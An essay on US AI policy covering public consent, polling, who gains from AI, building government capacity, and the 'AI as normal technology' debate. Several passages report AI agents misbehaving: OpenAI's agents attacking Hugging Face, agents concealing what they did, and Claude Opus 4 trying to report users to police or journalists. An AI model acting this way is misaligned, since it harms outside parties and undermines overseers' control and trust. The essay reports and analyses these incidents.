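Asking for consent makes sense only if refusal is possible. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied how American state governments discuss AI and found that they hardly considered slowing or refusing it. The researchers ran up to 64 search queries for each of the 50 states, identified 31 with AI committees, and analysed the reports of all 18 committees that had published one. They developed codes from seven randomly chosen reports, then one researcher applied the codes to all 18 and showed the findings to the rest of the team for agreement.

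The committees often presented AI as both revolutionary and unavoidable. Oklahoma's committee wrote that AI had "the potential to revolutionize the way our society operates". New Jersey's argued against waiting until people understood generative AI better: "The longer the State takes to expand adoption, the harder it will become." These committees believed that AI may transform society and concluded that they should hurry, so that belief does not by itself lead people towards restraint.

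The researchers also scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of 36 and risks 21. They then compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on 65 documents, mostly research.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 16% | 41% |
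| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |

State committees worried about jobs as often as researchers did, but much less often about who would hold power. The committees' sources may help explain this. New Jersey's report drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups.

The percentages come from a small sample, since 16% of 18 reports is only three. The comparison is also uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the repository's documents were written to classify risks. Ten of the committees wanted to improve government services with AI, and a committee with that task has little reason to discuss refusing it. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the same states think after the incidents of 2026.

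### What polls can show about consent

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents held this view. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

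These answers are good evidence that Americans have not embraced the present course, but much weaker evidence that they favor any particular alternative, because someone who answers "too quickly" may want a ban, a waiting period, more job training, or just a search engine without AI.

The results also depend on the choices pollsters offer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that mostly used forced choices and set each policy against the strongest objection to it. Respondents preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause on AI research, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls. It thought its more neutral wording might explain part of the gap.

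The Future of Life Institute released its own poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement. Of those polled, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts 16% of adults in a group that would accept either the fastest possible development or normal business processes, and another 16% in an ambiguous group. Regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and regulation "like software" were both among the three most popular approaches. Many respondents must therefore have supported two very different systems, since American companies need approval before they sell a new drug and generally don't before they sell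 software.

Public consent to AI, like a patient's consent to surgery, counts for little without understanding. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 34% of adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". But in the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who scored higher on a test of what AI can do were more worried about the risks, so public worry should not be put down to ignorance. People who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, but they have the most to gain from it.

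Public opinion also changes. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled. If public support were a legal condition for building superintelligence, lawmakers would have to decide when and where to measure it, and what to do if it later disappeared. Aguirre said that his institute had asked humanity, but it had asked 2,000 Americans. Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries covered by Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), so a vote that included everyone affected might favour going faster.

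Elections carry more authority than polls, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders told CNN AI had been a major campaign issue in the 2026 midterms. But voters choose candidates for many reasons. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will ever act against an industry that funds politicians, and thinks the remedy has to come from a president and cabinet. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for several days before deciding, would come closer to informed consent than a poll or a general election, though its members would not be accountable to anyone.

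Majorities may also block benefits that a minority needs. Most voters will never have a given rare disease, and they could approve a delay that barely affects them but leads to some patients' deaths. Supporters of the Statement reply that they want specialised AI tools for medicine to continue, and 83% of the institute's respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. An exemption for medical research would deal with many cases, but if only a far more general system could find the cure, patients would still be harmed by other people's caution. Leaving the choice to companies does not give patients a vote either, and a company may ignore a disease that too few people have.

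A majority could approve AI that ruins a minority. If most people gain cheaper services but clerks lose their livelihoods, a free vote does not make that outcome fair. The clerks also need some claim to the gains.

### Who gained from earlier technologies

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. In medieval England, mills and better farming methods raised output, but lords and the Church took much of the surplus. The cotton gin enriched American planters and helped slavery expand. British textile machines greatly increased production from the late eighteenth century, but real wages hardly rose for decades and working hours got longer. Wages grew strongly only later in the nineteenth century, when industries such as the railways created new kinds of work and unions and wider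 voting rights gave workers more power. Acemoglu later signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten clerks process 100 insurance claims a day, and an AI agent then lets one clerk supervise all 100 claims. Output per clerk rises from 10 claims to 100, but a second clerk would add nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one or to raise wages. If the agent instead made possible a new service that needed clerks, employers would compete for them and pay would rise. Even then, workers may need bargaining power to get their share.

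Economic historians still argue about how long British wages lagged and how much unions contributed to the recovery. Industrialisation made later generations vastly richer, but a weaver who lost his living in 1820 got nothing from his granddaughter's wages. Many Americans expect AI's gains to be shared unevenly too. In a YouGov poll summarised in AllMind AI's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast*, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone.

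### Taxes and transfers as an alternative

If unfair distribution is the problem, governments could let AI develop freely, tax the people who profit and compensate the people who lose. This seems more sensible than holding back a useful technology, but it is harder than it sounds. Suppose a firm replaces 100 clerks, each paid $40,000 a year, with AI agents that cost $1 million a year. It saves $3 million. A tax that took the entire saving would replace only three-quarters of the lost wages and leave the firm no reason to buy the agents. Compensation is easier to fund if the clerks find other work, if the tax also reaches the AI company's profits, or if AI makes the whole economy grow.

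The larger difficulty is political, because winners who could compensate losers may not do so. Most of the British weavers received no compensation. Workers have won a share of past gains partly because employers needed them. If AI removes that need, the clerks will depend on the goodwill of people who have become much richer and more powerful. Payments from those people can replace the clerks' income but not their standing or influence. Acemoglu and Johnson also object that adopting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would mean accepting a society in which a small elite creates the wealth and the rest live on what it hands over.

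These replies show that governments should probably arrange the transfers early, while workers can still bargain for them, but not that governments should restrict AI. Passing a tax law in advance would respond to AI's potential to transform society without regulating the technology. The distribution argument supports controls on development mainly where transfers would come too late or could not reach the people who lose out.

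Many of those people live abroad. If American AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippine government cannot easily tax the American owners, and American voters have little reason to pay compensation. Türk told UN News (2026) in February that there was "a huge issue of inequity" in AI and that countries everywhere needed to develop it. *The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the Statement, argues that without a global consensus on superintelligence "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". An American restriction on development would protect the workers in Manila while it lasted. It might also delay cheap medical advice and teaching for people in poorer countries, which now have the fewest doctors and teachers.

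## The case for building government capacity first

A government could accept that AI may transform society, and that the public should have a say in how, and still not know which rule to pass. Winter and Bullock, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote *Radical Optionality* in April 2026 with this predicament in mind. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to start immediately on acquiring the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate competently later. Their case starts from four assumptions:

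- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
- Such a technology, with civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

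They leave the defense of the first assumption to others. In July, Bullock (2026) relied on a weaker one, writing that the argument is overwhelmingly strong if there is even a small chance of such systems. The second assumption seems to weaken the fourth, because a government that doesn't know what transformative AI will be like can't be sure which experts to hire. But some skills, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and handling company secrets securely, would probably be useful however AI develops.

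### Why not leave AI to the market, or restrict it now?

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise do not intervene. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view, but they reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that transformative AI might have military uses as significant as those of nuclear fission. If it did, governments would insist on some control, and an unprepared government would probably regulate harshly and badly.

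This argument is persuasive about AI as a weapon, but less so about an AI agent that does most office work for less than a clerk's wage. Such an agent could transform society without giving the armed forces any particular reason to step in, so the third assumption is weaker for the economic changes that many people have in mind.

Winter and Bullock also reject restricting development now. They accept that a small chance of an infinitely bad outcome could in theory outweigh large benefits, but they doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run risk while research continued in authoritarian states. Since nobody can calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done society more good than harm in the long term. They admit that this rule is almost as rough as the precautionary principle. The rule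 also draws on a biased sample, since historians could not have recorded a technology that ended civilisation.

Their better argument is that governments have been poor at predicting technology, and a bad rule is hard to repeal once an industry has adapted to it. Congress, for example, regulated home taping in 1992, just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. Restrictions also need competent people to enforce them. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the risk that Europe will regulate without that expertise.

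### What governments would build

The first priority is information. Companies can publish some of it, as California and New York already require, but some is too sensitive, and Winter and Bullock would have companies report this privately to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, covering the results of safety tests and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at about one email every few months from each of roughly five companies. Their estimate excludes the work of running the tests, though the leading companies were already running many of them. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

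Independent auditors would then check whether companies had adequate safety policies and followed them. Employees would also get more protection for reporting dangers. California's protections for disclosing catastrophic risks cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company had broken no law.

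It is debatable whether reporting has to be compulsory. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) recommended that the government rely on voluntary sharing at first and plan for compulsory reporting in case that failed. But they also gave good reasons to expect it to fail. Lawyers reportedly advised one leading developer not to help the government assess weapons risks, because this might expose it to liability and regulation. Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, although later tests found similar behaviour in rival models. A company that looks for problems can therefore appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, and requiring every company to report would reduce that disadvantage.

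Somebody in government also has to understand the reports. In the United States this would mainly be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests models. Egan and colleagues found that CAISI received only $10–20 million in 2025, while its British counterpart was due to get $88 million the following year. They recommended $59.2 million a year for CAISI. Watney, who runs public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put the cost of a capable CAISI at about $84 million in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*.

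Funding alone may not attract the right people. The best-paid post in the relevant federal budget offered $164,000 a year, according to Egan and colleagues, while OpenAI was offering $200,000–370,000 plus shares for work on evaluations. Winter and Bullock suggest easier hiring rules and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

Their remaining measures are meant to stop governments from losing choices they already have:

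- Federal agencies would set security standards for AI companies and could make compliance a condition of government contracts. If a foreign state steals a model's weights, the government can no longer decide who may use it.
- Regulators, rather than legislators, would define which models count as "frontier". A vetoed California bill of 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model.
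- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.
- Allied governments would set up secure ways to share test results before they urgently needed them.

### Option value, with an example

Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, when more is known. Suppose a government spends $50 billion over ten years on testers, laboratories and secure channels for information. If transformative AI arrives in that time, the government makes a better decision than it otherwise would have and avoids a loss of $300 billion. If it doesn't arrive, the money is wasted. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives. The spending pays for itself on average if

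*p* × 300 billion > 50 billion,

that is, if *p* is more than one in six, or about 17%. At a 25% chance, the capacity is worth $75 billion on average, for a net gain of $25 billion. At the 10% that Karnofsky gave in 2016, it is worth only $30 billion and the government loses $20 billion.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss avoided. A 5% chance would be enough if that loss were $1 trillion, but the chance would have to exceed 50% if it were $100 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real loss avoided. It is smaller than the total damage AI might do, because it counts only what the government could prevent by being better prepared. Even in a catastrophe costing trillions, the capacity would avert nothing if ministers would do the same thing whatever the testers found.

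Actual proposals are much cheaper than the one in the example. At $84 million a year, CAISI would cost $840 million over a decade. If it alone could avert the $300 billion loss, it would pay for itself at any chance above 0.28%. If it could avert only a tenth of that loss, the threshold would be 2.8%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely this decade could still reasonably support spending on this scale.

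### How much spending the argument justifies

Winter and Bullock go much further. They write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of helping would still be "justified a thousand times over in expectation". Clark (2026) quotes a softer version in *Import AI 456*, with "an extraordinary amount of money" instead of "an almost unlimited amount".

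The value of a 5% chance of helping depends on how much the measure would help. To return a thousand times its cost on average, a measure with a 5% chance of working must yield 20,000 times its cost when it works. For the $840 million agency, that is about $17 trillion, which is conceivable if one good decision prevented a global disaster. For the $50 billion programme, it is $1,000 trillion, roughly a decade of world output. With the $300 billion benefit used above, a 5% chance is worth $15 billion, so the $50 billion programme would lose $35 billion on average.

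The economist Charles Jones works out the right amount more carefully in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones starts with a 1% risk over ten years and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations are given no weight.

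Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which is thousands of times what anyone proposes for CAISI. But in a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety with his starting values, but only about 30 cents' worth if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

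A return of three dollars for every dollar spent is excellent, but it is far below a thousand. Winter and Bullock could fairly reply that the first $84 million spent on testing will do far more good per dollar than a programme costing trillions. That seems likely, but it supports funding the most useful things first and stopping when the returns fall.

The five percent claim also assumes that a measure does nothing worse than waste money the other 95% of the time. If a measure has a 5% chance of saving $300 billion and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, it does $5 billion of net harm on average, even if it is free. Winter and Bullock avoid this problem by limiting their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but it can be hard to tell which measures those are. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that governments should adopt AI themselves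 to keep up, but warns that doing so hastily could speed up arms races or let somebody exploit the systems. Watney would like an observatory to test, under careful controls, how far the strongest models can go on dangerous tasks. This could give society time to prepare its defences, but a leak could help the people the observatory was meant to guard against.

Similar reasoning would apply to engineered plagues, nuclear war and other, more speculative dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each would be worth the cost of averting on its own. Spending 15.8% of GDP on each of seven dangers would take more than the country's entire output. *Dynamic benefit-cost analysis for uncertain futures* adds the political difficulty that specialists who each press for action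 on their own crisis can exhaust the resources society needs for whatever actually happens.

This objection has little force against cheap measures. Governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and few people find that absurd. Supporters of an expensive programme must show that transformative AI is more likely than the rival dangers, or that money does more to reduce its risks. The evidence for the first assumption then matters a great deal.

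### Whether agencies would overuse their powers

Opponents of regulation may well suspect that an agency built to prepare for regulation will want to regulate. Bullock compares building such an agency to giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies will not "start hallucinating nails". Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are mostly ways to gather information, such as reports, tests and hiring, and give officials little power to abuse. Where abuse is possible, they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

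Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations, doubts the first reply because he thinks a sufficiently motivated government can make an authority far more forceful than its drafters imagined. Some of Winter and Bullock's own advice adds to the worry. They want governments to hire more top experts than current rules require, and staff with too little to do tend to find more work. They also describe auditing as the "next step" after reporting, which is the progression an opponent would expect.

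Supervision by politicians helps against an overeager agency but not against an overbearing president. Winter and Bullock recognise this, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be abusing wartime and national security powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers off their list and suggest that legislators bar officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. Somebody would first have to develop reliable tests for whether a system would obey such orders.

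An agency that can redefine a "frontier model" or skip public consultation can keep up with the technology, but this also weakens democratic consent by giving voters less say. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government is more likely to seize control of AI in a panic, which would be worse for democracy. Watney's history gives this some support, since Congress tends to do little for years and then a great deal after a shock, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

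A government might overuse its capacity to regulate AI, but keeping it ignorant does little to prevent this, because a legislature can ban a model without employing anyone who understands it. Bullock expects that if the public suddenly demanded action, even AI companies might prefer a government able to regulate in a targeted way.

### Whether preparation would be too slow

People who want restrictions now object that building capacity first could take too long. Winter and Bullock themselves assume that it takes years. Watney wrote in July 2026 that researchers at AI companies saw a realistic chance of recursive self-improvement starting within 12 to 24 months. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had given a range of two to ten years. At the short end of either range, a government could still be recruiting experts when it needed their advice.

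Suppose the worked example also includes a 50% chance that transformative AI, if it arrives during the decade, comes before the new capacity is ready. The average loss avoided then falls from $300 billion to $150 billion, and the spending is justified only if the chance of arrival exceeds one in three. Short timelines can therefore reduce the value of preparation, even though they make it more urgent.

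Watney suggests building technical institutions outside government, where they can grow faster, and absorbing them into the state later. He also wants people to draft laws in advance, so that legislators can draw on them after a shock instead of acting in panic. This would save time, but an institution still has to outlast the politicians who created it, and he worries that each administration will gut what the last one built.

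Winter and Bullock concede that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. But they do not say what evidence should trigger it. They recommend conditional rules, but someone would have to choose the trigger now, with the same limited knowledge that made Winter and Bullock cautious about regulating.

They also tell supporters of restriction to back these measures while campaigning for stronger ones, since an international ban or a halt to building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That was reasonable advice in April. But by early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals in Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, that would let the government block dangerous models as well as test them. Someone who expects only a year or two of warning has little reason to settle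 for testing alone.

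## The case against special rules based on AI's potential

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare because they think AI may one day need its own rules, but others doubt that AI's potential justifies special rules at all. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt, as they did to electricity. Free-market writers such as Thierer think competition, lawsuits and existing law usually deal with new technologies better than advance restrictions do.

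A person can hold either position and still think AI is important. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". He and the people who want special rules disagree about how fast the change will come and whether humans will stay in control of it.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

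Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can expect it to spread in a similar way. They divide that process into three stages, each with its own speed limits:

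- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. It needs computing power, money and fresh ideas, and researchers tend to crowd around whatever is already popular. They neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades.
- Innovation turns methods into products. The program AlphaZero could master chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let cars learn by crashing.
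- Diffusion is the spread of those products into actual use. People have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work, which took factories about forty years in the case of electricity.

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why the later stages are hard to hurry. The tool did well in tests by its maker, the software company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in Epic's tests it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. That failure gives hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly, regardless of what its maker promises.

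Narayanan and Kapoor also cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, and today's models are much stronger. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan offered a better test from programming. Many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he says they release software only moderately faster and still need programmers. This supports his view that automating tasks does not necessarily transform an industry. However, this evidence covers one industry over about a year, and electric motors also looked disappointing until factory owners learned how to use them.

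If the economy takes decades to absorb AI, lawmakers can watch for harms and respond to them, and voters can consent to the changes gradually. But AI could ruin a particular occupation within three years even if the economy as a whole takes thirty to absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted in 2025 that copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs.

### Rules for uses, and resilience

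Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus on how people use AI, because whether an ability is harmful usually depends on the context. For example, a criminal might ask a model to write a persuasive email from a bank, and the request could look the same as one for an advertising campaign. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, and a criminal could get around a weaker safeguard by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training will catch more frauds, and they work just as well when a human wrote the email.

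Arbel and colleagues start from a similar fact, that people can cheaply strip a model of its safeguards, but conclude that governments must license models before anyone develops them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should not depend on the model. Which approach is better depends largely on whether good defences exist outside the model. They do for fraud, but society has much less practice in stopping large numbers of AI agents that are already loose on the internet.

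Their general strategy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. It includes funding research on AI's risks, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems, hiring technical experts into government, and defending institutions such as the free press. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Several are also on Winter and Bullock's list, which suggests that people can agree on many policies even if they disagree about transformative AI.

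Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences to build models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also think the limits create single points of failure. If everyone relies on three companies' models, a flaw in one of them exposes a third of the economy, and a single theft can undo the whole policy. Having fewer suppliers would also give each one more power, and they worry about concentrated power more than about rogue AI.

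They acknowledge that one part of their programme is a gamble. They favour more competition and wide access to models, including open ones, so that defenders have good tools. If AI did become uncontrollable, wide access would make it harder to contain. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But governments can't recall an open model after its release, so changing course would affect only later models.

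Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the risk is zero, and that research might settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. The comparison is a good argument for research, but astronomers can measure an asteroid without making it more dangerous, while AI researchers may have to build the systems they are worried about to settle some questions.

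### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things anyone had written about AI. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was still average and unemployment was under 5%.

But Thompson worries about what happens if AI starts to improve itself. Cars also changed the world, he wrote, "but they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who forecast a 60% chance that AI will start to improve itself by 2028.

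Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month, again through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They read Thompson as saying that AI is abnormal because its abilities are emergent, meaning they can surprise even the developers. In his view, this could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply limits what their theory of diffusion can prove. A bank that adopts AI must retrain its staff, rebuild its systems and satisfy its regulators, but a criminal who wants to rob the bank can use a new model on the day he gets it. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect slow changes in employment and output, but it gives almost no information about misuse. They reject the argument that ordinary productivity figures prove AI is safe.

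For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan look at whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Security improved because software companies ran the same tools on their own code, and had deeper access to it than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan still think the next generation of tools poses a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, since few of them have anyone to run such tools.

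They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three marks:

- It restricts people because of anticipated harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a less restrictive policy could deal with the risk.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, but none of them rules it out. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence has the first mark but lacks the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If a terrorist uses a company's model to make a virus, the terrorist, not the company, is directly responsible. If the company's own agents escape and attack a hospital, the company is the obvious party to restrict.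 Rules against misuse, the main subject of the exchange, therefore need a much stronger justification under this test than rules against loss of control.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that extraordinary measures would work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has been enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle in AI, and in May they estimated that open models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To delay AI by more than a few months, a government would have to restrict open models, then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where the restrictions would stop.

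The question is reasonable, and some people have since given fairly precise answers, such as Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The claim about obstacles is more doubtful, because advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest and defensible policy, but they think these controls do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading once open models have them.

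### After the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of several incidents that came to light over the summer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had failed to take adequate precautions, and wrote that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also agreed with AI safety researchers that new policies were urgent, because more capable agents would be harder to control.

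Kapoor and Narayanan recommend stronger measures than the word "normal" suggests. They argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They want governments and companies to invest in control (restricting and monitoring what agents can do) ahead of further work on alignment (training agents not to misbehave). They even adopt Amodei's phrase, writing that standards for how AI companies organise themselves should be "a key way to pace the frontier".

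They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. The last admission weakens the case for regulating only uses. A rule about customers' uses would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no customer was using them. If such incidents justify any regulation, some of it has to apply to what companies do before they release a model.

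Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another of their claims, that AI's dangers will grow continuously, with warning signs. The agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from being able to do serious harm, and they were bad at hiding what they had done. This is real evidence against the fear that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe, but early warnings help only if somebody acts on them. The record will also always make rogue agents look worse at hiding than they are, because investigators can only report the agents they catch.

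Reports that AI was speeding up AI research also challenged Narayanan's framework, which he had defended in his July keynote "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was carrying out, and some readers thought an explosion of machine intelligence was near. Narayanan disagreed because he expects companies to hand over any task they can specify, leaving humans with the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. Humans would therefore limit the speed of research, which he welcomes because it also gives them a chance to notice problems.

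He made an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no human involvement. He wrote that humans could lose control of the process at this point, and that the loop is arguably a better target for regulation than compute thresholds, which impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets the same loop. A leading critic of special rules for AI has thus identified something to regulate before it has happened or hurt anyone. His reason is still narrower than AI's general potential, since he names a specific process and explains what people would lose if it went ahead. He has not abandoned the framework either, and discussed it in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

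### Whether resilience would arrive in time

An example with invented figures shows how resilience and restriction interact. Suppose a new model can break into hospital computers. If the government does nothing, the company releases it at once. If the government blocks the release, an open model with the same ability appears six months later. Hospitals need 24 months to fix their systems, or 12 if the government pays for help.

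| Policy | Attackers have the ability from | Hospitals are secure from | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 |
| Block the release | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 |
| Pay for repairs | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 |
| Both | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |

Paying for repairs does more good here than blocking the release, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Neither policy closes the gap, but each is still useful when combined with the other. If open models took two years to catch up, blocking the release would be enough without any extra money. If the government had started paying for repairs a year before the model existed, the hospitals would have been ready and there would have been no reason to block the release. Resilience works best when governments start before they know which danger is coming, but starting that early is also the hardest part of the policy to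 persuade voters to support.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some of this. They wrote that well-designed testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They described Project Glasswing as important but insufficient. Through that project, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of a model good at finding software flaws. A brief restriction can therefore be one of the tools of resilience, but they object to treating restriction as the main defence.

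The greater difficulty is that governments have not done the work. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must coordinate, and thousands of hospitals and schools must follow advice. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and the company bears most of the burden. Because American government has become slow at ordinary policymaking, extraordinary policymaking looks attractive. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That would be valuable for many reasons, but a legislator cannot count on it happening before the next model is released.

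Resilience also shifts costs away from AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as an advantage, but someone has to pay for the hospitals' repairs. If taxpayers pay, they subsidise a risk that AI companies create and profit from. A tax on AI companies could fund the work without restricting any model, and Narayanan and Kapoor have already suggested such taxes to support journalism and the arts.

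For some dangers, there are few resilience measures to fund yet. Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing such systems and preparing infrastructure to survive them. The options are somewhat better for biological threats, because companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, without knowing whether a customer had help from AI. But resilience depends on survivors who can recover and learn, so it is not a sufficient response to a harm that might leave no survivors.

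### Permissionless innovation

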